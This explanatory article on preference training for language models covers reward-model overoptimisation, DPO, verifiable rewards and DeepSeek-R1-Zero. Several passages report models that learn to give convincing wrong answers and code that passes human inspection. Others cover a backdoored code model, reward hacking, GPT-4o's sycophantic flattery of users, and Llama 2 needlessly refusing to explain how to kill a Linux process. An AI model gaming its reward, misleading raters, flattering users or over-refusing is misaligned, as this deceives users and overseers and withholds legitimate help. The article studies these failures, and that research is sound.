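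Wen and colleagues also ran the same kind of training with a true reward, given only for a correct choice or for passing all the tests. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imitation of human judgement. This control, which the researchers checked with people on 160 of the questions, comes close to separating the effects of poor judging from those of too little training. Accuracy could improve with these starting models and this algorithm, but it didn't with the rewards based on human judgement.

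The experiment is the best direct support for Douglas's explanation, but it has limits. Only the Chatbot Arena reward came from pairwise comparisons. The programming reward was a crude rule, so that result depends on how well two easy tests approximate a person's judgment. The judges also assessed one output at a time. If they had seen two conflicting programs side by side, they would at least have known that one must be wrong.

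The question-answering result has another weakness. The paper's summary of the training data lists the question and the two options as inputs to the policy, and adds the chosen answer and its argument for the reward model trained on verdicts. It doesn't list the passage for either, although some of the trained model's arguments quoted from it. A reward model without the passage cannot check a quotation, so it would reward convincing inventions even if the people whose verdicts trained it had judged perfectly. Programming doesn't have this problem, since a test runs the actual program. Both models were also small, and larger ones might have earned approval more easily by being right.

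### Two public cases from April 2025

The same gap between approval and quality appeared in two commercial products within a month. Meta released its Llama 4 models at the start of April 2025 and promoted the high rank of one of them, Maverick, on Chatbot Arena (by then also called LMArena). The model on the site was an "experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it ranked second, or fifth when the site corrected for style features such as length and formatting. The site later added the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd as of 12 April.

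The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. The operators said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2025).

The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference, because many models on the site had almost the same score. Rank 32 was also not a fair measure of the released model's abilities, since the model scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used Anthropic model, on an index of seven standardised tests, including reasoning, coding and mathematics. The case shows how far tuning can move a model's public ranking, but not whether the tuned version solved more or fewer problems, because The Decoder gives no test scores for that version.

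Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site before the Llama 4 release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). When a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, luck inflates that score. If 27 equally good models are scored with some random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high.

In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers describe such gains as fitting the model to the site rather than improving its general quality. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

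Later that month, on 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

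The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier post, which Willison quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, results on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover maths and coding as well as chat, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively, a decision it later called wrong. A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, but it has the same weakness as a comparison, because a user who has just received bad advice in a pleasant tone cannot yet know that the advice was bad.

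### Help for raters

One reply is that companies can get better judgements by hiring experts, giving them more time, and supplying tools that point out mistakes. Wen and colleagues' reading task strongly supports this, because several readers without a time limit established the correct answers to questions that a single reader with three minutes often got wrong.

Hosking and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Careful checking found factual errors in 20.3% of ordinary outputs, nearly five times the share the crowd workers reported. Someone willing to look could have found most of the mistakes in the news summaries and product descriptions.

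Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. They also cite a finding by Perry and colleagues that people overlook security flaws introduced by coding assistants. These flaws are hard to notice in normal use because the program still does what the user wanted.

Expertise helped only to a point in Wen and colleagues' programming task. The ten students were the best half of the original recruits, had practised on the interface and could run the code, but they still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Professional programmers with a whole day might have rejected almost all of them, but a company paying for that much expert time could afford only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of comparisons that a reward model typically needs.

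A cheaper remedy is to ask several people and take a vote, which helps only when each person is right more often than not. With five independent raters, the majority is right 68% of the time if each rater is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if a persuasive error brings each rater down to 40%. Raters who share a misconception don't make independent mistakes, so voting improves accuracy less in practice.

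AI tools can do some of the checking. Researchers have tried models that criticise an answer, write tests for a program, break a problem into smaller steps or debate each other in front of a human judge. McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that critiques from a language model help people catch bugs in model-written code. Results on debate are mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

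Wen and colleagues point out that few of these methods have been tested on the subtle, misleading errors that preference training can produce, so a method that works on ordinary mistakes may fail on these. Hosking and colleagues cite an example from Si and colleagues, who found that a model's explanations help people check claims unless the explanations are convincing but wrong.

Wen and colleagues tried one automatic check on a model they had trained to write code. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes an output. This kind of probe had separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. It did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' model, which had learned to write code that passed human inspection.

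## 2022 to 2024: how far a learned reward can be pushed

When a policy is trained harder against a learned reward in experiments, quality peaks and then falls, or test scores level off while the reward keeps rising. In theory, harder training works surprisingly well, even when raters can't check an answer properly. Those raters still pick the correct answer some of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices may contain a little information about correctness, and training harder against it seems like a way to get more of that information into the policy.

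### Deriving the best policy

For a single prompt, the standard objective for a policy π with starting model π_ref is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The reward r(y) equals β · log e^(r(y)/β), so both terms fit into one logarithm:

J(π) = β · Σ π(y) · log( π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

The top of the fraction is the answer's starting probability, scaled up or down according to its reward. These scaled values don't usually add up to one, but dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

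π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this algebra line by line, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result using calculus.

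Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a rule for updating beliefs. The starting model is the prior, and the reward is evidence that shifts it. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would always write the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward were perfect. Their interpretation also separates the failure of choosing a bad target π* from the failure of training to reach it.

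### What a weak signal is worth

Suppose a model solves a maths problem in 10% of its attempts, and its right and wrong answers are alike in every other way. Raters who pick the right answer with probability p give it, as shown earlier, a lead of log( p / (1 − p) ) points in the reward model. The exponential in π* cancels the logarithm, so the best policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by

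( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

With p at 60% and β at 1, the factor is 1.5. The odds of success rise from 1/9 to 1.5/9, so the success rate rises from 10% to 14%.

| Raters pick the right answer | Success rate with β = 1 | Success rate with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 8% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% | 36% |
| 90% | 50% | 99.9% |

No value of β helps when raters are only guessing, but any accuracy above 50% seems to be enough, because a small enough β pushes the success rate arbitrarily close to 100%. With raters who are right 60% of the time and β at 0.1, the success rate reaches 87%.

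A smaller β also amplifies everything else in the reward. If raters pick the longer answer 70% of the time, as in the earlier example, and half of the model's answers are long, the best policy writes long answers 70% of the time with β at 1 and 97% of the time with β at 0.25. That may be harmless if length and correctness are unrelated. But if the right answers to a problem all happen to be short and the wrong ones long, the length bias outweighs the 60% signal, and the success rate falls from 10% to 7% with β at 1 and to 2% with β at 0.25.

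The starting model matters as much as the raters. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. If raters prefer an answer 90% of the time and it starts at one in a million, its probability rises to about nine in a million with β at 1, and to only 0.65% with β at 0.25.

All of this describes an ideal optimum, which finite training may not reach. The calculation also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on easy problems could help with hard ones or do damage elsewhere in ways the formula doesn't cover. The first of the calculation's assumptions to fail is that the reward model keeps scoring answers correctly however far the policy moves.

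### Where quality peaks

Measuring that failure with real people would take an enormous number of labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a model. The researchers treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimised against each proxy and used the gold model to score the resulting answers.

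They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, with no training of the policy at all. The other was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. For both, they measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence. These formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · ( a − b · d )

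reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · ( a − b · log d )

The numbers a and b are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, a reflects how much of the early progress is real, and b reflects how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable.

Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = a / 2b for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It then falls, and best-of-n returns to its starting quality at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

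Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This extrapolation is smaller than it sounds, because the distance grows by only about 30%. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

One test prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten attempts, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave that answer 0.48. Out of a hundred, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, well above the sponge, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a definition of a pothole. The gold model gave that 0.55, more than it gave the correct answer, so the scores this experiment treats as the truth are sometimes wrong too. Results on single prompts are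 also far more erratic than the averages the formulas describe.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the shape of the curve. If a proxy's score is true quality plus random noise, choosing answers with high scores partly means choosing answers whose noise happens to be high. If quality and noise vary equally, half of any gain in the score would be real. This kind of noise can slow progress but can't reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping.

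Better proxies moved the peak further out. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many different comparisons made a large difference, but training on the same comparisons four times had no effect.

The KL penalty had less effect than its role in the theory suggests. The gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only limited how far the policy moved from that model, as ending training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

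Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should help more. If training covers the same total distance in k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the formula gains a term of b · d · log k. At the distance where improvement from a single round peaks, two rounds would give 69% more improvement. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, and the researchers didn't test it. It fits the Atari experiments, where policies stopped exploiting the reward model once people kept comparing new clips.

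The gold model doesn't make the errors that human raters make when they are tired or swayed by a confident tone, so the experiment measures only the error between the labels and the reward model. Human raters' own errors add to it. A policy at the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve could still have learned to give wrong answers that people like.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took the formula already used for reinforcement learning and fitted it to policies trained directly on pairs, with methods such as DPO. With quality measured by GPT-4's judgements, the formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and distance but didn't eliminate the overoptimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of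 Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and says it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported reward hacking in its own training in 2025.

### Test scores that level off

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested problem-solving directly, which the gold score does not do. They trained more than 20 models of 9 billion, 32 billion or about 200 billion parameters, varying the size of the policy, the size of the reward model and the amount of training.

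Their reward model learned from the usual preference pairs for open-ended chat, and from labels marking each answer as right or wrong for maths and programming. We can therefore learn little about human taste from the maths and coding results. They show what happens when a policy trains against a learned prediction of correctness, which ought to be the easier case.

The table gives scores for the 9-billion-parameter policy before and after training with PPO. MATH consists of competition problems, GPQA of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems. Training used 16 answers per prompt for the last column and four for the two columns before it.

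| Test | Before | 9B reward model | 32B reward model | 32B reward model, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 33.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 69.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 | 53.6 |

With the larger reward model, the training raised scores on the hardest reasoning tests by three to five points. Quadrupling the number of answers per prompt then added almost nothing. Scores on MMLU, which depends mostly on knowledge from the original training, fell slightly. Replacing PPO with GRPO, an algorithm that needs less computation and scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, gave similar average scores.

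More prompts didn't help much either. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000, but during training, scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly and then flattened, while the reward kept rising steadily. This is milder than what Gao and colleagues saw, because the scores stalled rather than collapsed. In both experiments, though, the reward kept rising after the model had stopped improving.

Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench shrank from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. Gao and colleagues had also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy improved less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and that the quality of both peaked at almost the same distance. This may be partly because a stronger model starts with fewer easy mistakes to fix.

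This result is for a large policy trained with a smaller reward model. It seems to contradict Anthropic's 2022 results, in which preference training improved large models and made small ones worse, but Anthropic enlarged the reward model along with the policy.

In chat, by contrast, policies did clearly better with the smaller reward model. Hou and colleagues tested this on AlignBench, a benchmark of general assistance, after removing its maths and reasoning questions. Training with 16 answers per prompt made the results significantly worse. The researchers suggest that the larger reward model had learned more of the noise in people's preferences. If so, the extra capacity that helped where the labels were facts was harmful where they were opinions, although a single chat benchmark can't settle that.

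Poor information in the reward only partly explains the plateau. When Hou and colleagues used the same reward models to pick the best of several answers, scores on reasoning tests improved much more than after training. The reward model could rank good answers highly even when the trained policy still didn't reliably produce them. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, training had an imperfect target and also failed to reach it.

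### The share of computing power

Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used about 1.6% as much computing power as GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues report 60 petaflop/s-days for the reinforcement learning, including the updates on GPT-3's original text, and 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-3's original training took 3,640. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.)

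Douglas's argument that computation is a decent proxy for new knowledge would explain why such a small amount of training added so little knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues were more optimistic about the same figures, concluding that more training of this kind looked like a better use of money than larger models for their customers' prompts.

The experiments by Gao and Hou suggest that using more computation wouldn't have changed much by itself. With a fixed reward model, ten times the computation mostly trains the policy past the point where its actual performance levels off or starts to fall. Reinforcement learning's small share of computation may be as much a result of the method's limits as their cause, since a developer has little reason to continue past that point.

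The labels also contain little information. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of nine contains at most 18.5 bits. Even if InstructGPT's labellers had ranked nine answers for all 33,000 prompts, the rankings would total about 76 kilobytes. That is plenty for teaching a model to answer the question and stop rambling, but very little for teaching mathematics. However, the reward model starts out as a trained language model and already has knowledge of its own, so the policy can learn more from its scores than the labels contain.

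### Accurate reward models and good results

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the wider problem objective mismatch. Developers check the reward model against people's choices, the policy against the reward, and the finished model against test results or users' opinions. Lambert and Calandra point out that nobody had proved that progress on one of these brings progress on the next. Reward models usually predict only 60% to 75% of the choices in data they haven't seen, and much of what they get right may concern things that don't help the user. One of the paper's examples is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. DPO merges the reward model with the policy, but it can't ensure that the preference data match what the tests measure. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no experiments, so the evidence had to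 come from later work.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared the accuracy of 113 reward models on its benchmark with their results in best-of-16 sampling. In the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good answer among four, on subjects that include maths, factual accuracy and following precise instructions. Accuracy correlated strongly (0.87) with the average best-of-16 result on tests such as MATH and HumanEval+, a stricter version of the HumanEval programming test.

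With PPO, the link between a reward model's benchmark score and the policy's performance nearly disappeared. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 of the reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similar policy performance. Some top-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built on a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts.

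That common level was still well above the start. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests after supervised fine-tuning and about 60 after preference training, whether by PPO or DPO. Preference training with a standard recipe clearly raised benchmark scores here, but they reached another plateau, since better reward models didn't raise them much further.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found the same difference between best-of-n selection and training. Three kinds of reward model did about equally well at best-of-n, but policies trained with two of them soon got worse through reward hacking. Best-of-n only chooses among the starting model's answers, which are the kind reward models are usually trained on, while PPO changes the policy so that it produces different kinds of answers.

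The choice of benchmark also affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of policies trained with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and found that accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the differences between the policies, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy was a much worse predictor when measured on different prompts from those used in training.

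*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. On one benchmark, the reward models' accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained policies' results, compared with 0.95 for a score that also required sound reasons. Presumably, a reward model that chooses correctly for unsound reasons will make mistakes once the policy produces unfamiliar answers.

The formula for the best policy multiplies probabilities by e^(r/β), so training soon fills the policy's output with answers near the top of the reward scale, and reward errors there should do the most harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes this argument and measures the accuracy of rewards based on written lists of criteria. These rewards agreed with a reference judge on 66.2% of low-reward comparisons but only 40.3% of high-reward ones. Revising the criteria using four pairs of excellent answers raised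 agreement on high-reward comparisons to 49.2%, and the trained policies improved too.

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. They measure the spread of scores as the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers. Accuracy doesn't capture this spread because it depends only on the order of the scores.

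They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a strong reward model in place of human judgement. One of their rewards ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were close together, with a variance of 0.11. Another ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.63. True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training directly on the true reward. Over a longer run, quality with the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

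Across this small set of rewards, the early gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, largely because the set included that deliberately squeezed reward. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model for one policy wasn't always the best for another.

Their result applies directly to hard problems. If a policy solves a problem with probability q, and the reward model scores right answers g points above wrong ones, the variance of the reward is q · (1 − q) · g². A problem solved once in a thousand attempts therefore gives about a ninetieth of the variance of one solved once in ten, however good the reward model is. With 16 answers per prompt, as in Hou and colleagues' larger runs, more than 98% of the batches for the harder problem would contain no right answer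 to reward.

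## 2024 and 2025: the same training with rewards for correct answers

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a passage Willison quotes that the reward model used to train language models "is just a vibe check". He explained that it gives high scores to the kinds of answers raters tend to like, which makes it "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans", a different objective from solving the problem. He added that developers can't run the training for long, because the language model soon learns to game the reward model.

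Karpathy contrasted this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players after training on games against itself. As The Decoder reports, he imagined training it on human feedback instead. People would choose which of two board positions they preferred, and about 100,000 of these choices would train a reward model. AlphaGo would then have learned to reach positions that looked good to people, whose impressions are a poor guide to moves they don't yet understand.

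He also saw why nobody had replaced the vibe check. Go has a winner, but it is hard to define winning for summarising an article, telling a joke or answering a vague question about installing software. Mathematics and programming are easier, because a program can check many of the answers. In 2024 and 2025, several groups trained language models by rewarding correct answers, and some changed only one part of the method at a time.

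### Direct preference optimization

One such change keeps the pairs but replaces the human judge with an answer key. The experiments that did this used DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the formula for the best policy, in which an answer's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/β), divided by a total Z. Solving that formula for the reward gives

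r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

So every policy implies a reward, which depends on how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the starting model did. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

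loss = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the winner ten times as likely and the loser a tenth as likely. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.3) = 0.46, and the loss falls to 0.49. The updates are largest for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

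"Direct Preference Optimization" tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising posts and replying in a dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO did at least as well as PPO with a reward model, but none of these tasks measures problem-solving.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If training makes the winner ten times *less* likely and the loser a thousand times less likely, the loss is again 0.49. The policy has then moved probability from both answers to others that may not be in the data. That may do little harm in a chat, where many replies are acceptable, but a maths problem usually has one right answer.

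### Pairs with a correct winner

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, labelled the pairs by checking answers. They started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, the school maths test. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, each with its working and a final answer. A program compared the final answers with the known one, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to ten pairs per problem. If none of the model's solutions was correct, they used the human-written one.

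They trained the model on these pairs, had the new model write fresh solutions to the same problems, and repeated the process for four rounds. Their loss was the DPO loss plus a second term:

− log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|

Here |y_w| is the length of the winning solution in tokens. This term rewards the policy for making the winning solution more likely in absolute terms, which counteracts the tendency for both answers to become less likely. The researchers ran the same procedure for three rounds on MATH (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The table gives the percentage of test questions that each version answered correctly.

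| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-chat) | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Imitating the correct solutions only | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| Plain DPO on the pairs | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO with the second term, first round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| DPO with the second term, last round | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

Imitating GSM8K's human-written solutions gave only 63.5%. The incorrect solutions were therefore useful, and the researchers' measurements suggest why. When the model only imitated correct solutions, the probability of the incorrect ones rose too, because the two share most of their wording. Plain DPO on GSM8K lowered the probability of the correct solutions. Combining imitation with DPO made the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

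A second round of training on new solutions also helped more than extra pairs in the first round. It raised the GSM8K score to 78.0%, while doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised it to 74.8%. But the gains shrank quickly, and the fourth round added only half a percentage point.

Llama-2-chat had already been trained on human feedback. It scored 55.6%, close to the 56.8% that Meta reported for the base model with eight examples in the prompt, so the earlier training had apparently done little for school maths. Training on pairs labelled by an answer key then raised the score by 26 points. The pairwise format therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning mathematics, and the source of the labels is a much more likely obstacle.

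The experiment doesn't prove that the labels were the obstacle, because Pang and colleagues did not ask people to label the same pairs. They note that earlier methods that also used repeated rounds of pairs, but chose the winner differently, improved reasoning only modestly at best. In one, the model judged its own answers, and in another, the human-written answer always won. Those studies also differed in other ways.

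Correct labels weren't enough by themselves either, since plain DPO on the same pairs gained six points on GSM8K but nothing on MATH. Adding the second term doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that it made a maths model worse. That project's strongest model had first gone through three passes of supervised fine-tuning, which may have made the extra term unnecessary.

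### Scores after each stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports test scores after every stage of training for models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. The second was a version of DPO that corrects for answer length, using about 350,000 pairs of answers in which GPT-4o had picked the better one. The third was reinforcement learning with PPO, in which a program checked each answer and gave a reward of 10 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers called this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the standard objective but replaces the reward model with the checking program.

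The third stage used about 30,000 prompts. Half were training problems from GSM8K and MATH, and the other half contained instructions that a program can verify, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. AlpacaEval 2, the last test in the table for each model, measures the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length.

| Model size and test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
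|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion: MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8 billion: GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8 billion: AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 70 billion: MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 70 billion: GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| 70 billion: AlpacaEval 2 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| 405 billion: MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| 405 billion: GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| 405 billion: AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

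This is one of the clearest cases of preference training improving problem-solving. DPO raised the MATH scores of the two smaller models by 10.5 and 8.6 points, several times the gain from the training with verifiable rewards that followed. In the largest model, though, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, and training with verifiable rewards then raised it by 7.4.

DPO came before training with verifiable rewards, so it got the easier gains, and a comparison of the two stages favours it. When Lambert and colleagues skipped DPO in a side experiment on GSM8K, verifiable rewards brought the model to the same level on the training problems as with DPO, although starting from the stronger DPO model usually gave better test results. The final stage also changed the 70-billion-parameter model only slightly, with the KL divergence from its starting point staying well below 1.

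GPT-4o is also a different kind of judge from a contractor with three minutes per answer. It can solve many of these problems itself, and about 35,000 of the prompts available for the DPO stage were mathematical. If it often recognised the correct solution, its labels partly reflected correctness. That would make the result compatible with Douglas's explanation, which is poor human judgement. Two other findings complicate this account. Adding pairs written for maths or coding did not improve scores on the corresponding tests. When five language models of varying strength judged the same 10,000 general prompts and answers, the resulting policies' average scores differed by only 0.7 points.

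Much also depended on the algorithm and its settings. In an early comparison, Lambert and colleagues tried 11 combinations on one public set of AI-labelled pairs. Two beat the starting model's average test score, one matched it, and eight scored below it. In a later comparison, PPO with a reward model did about as well as DPO, or slightly worse, and took about 14 times as much computing time.

In the cleanest test of the reward, the researchers used PPO and the GSM8K problems throughout, and changed only whether they added a reward model's score to the reward from checking the answer. The policies did better on GSM8K without the reward model, and their average scores over all the tests were less erratic. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' control experiment, in which a true reward raised accuracy and rewards based on human judgement did not.

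In training with verifiable rewards, policies that moved further from the starting model usually had lower average scores. Some runs of the smallest model reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other tests.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used verifiable rewards on a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the Chinese company DeepSeek's largest base model at the time, using reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could discover.

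Their algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO normally needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO does without it by comparing answers to the same question. The policy writes 16 answers, each gets a reward r, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each answer:

A = ( r − mean of the 16 rewards ) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

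Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on the size of each update. If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question.

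Adding the same amount to all 16 rewards would change none of the advantages, so GRPO, like learning from pairwise comparisons, uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Those differences now come from checking the answers against an answer key instead of from human preferences.

A program compared final answers in maths with the known ones and ran code against tests. A second, equally weighted reward went to answers that put the working and the final answer in the required places. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was clear or even valid.

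The KL coefficient β was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Under the e^(r/β) rule, a one-point reward would multiply an answer's odds by e^1000, so the penalty barely restrained the policy. Such a weak penalty would be risky with a learned reward, which becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from familiar answers, but an answer key is just as accurate for unfamiliar ones.

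During training, the model's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

Guo and colleagues chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning, whether to score final answers or individual steps, because they had found such models open to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. Hou and colleagues' results support this decision, since their policies' maths and coding scores levelled off while the learned reward kept rising.

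DeepSeek had also made an ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model. The table compares the two models' results in percent. Language models judged the answers in the last two tests.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 |
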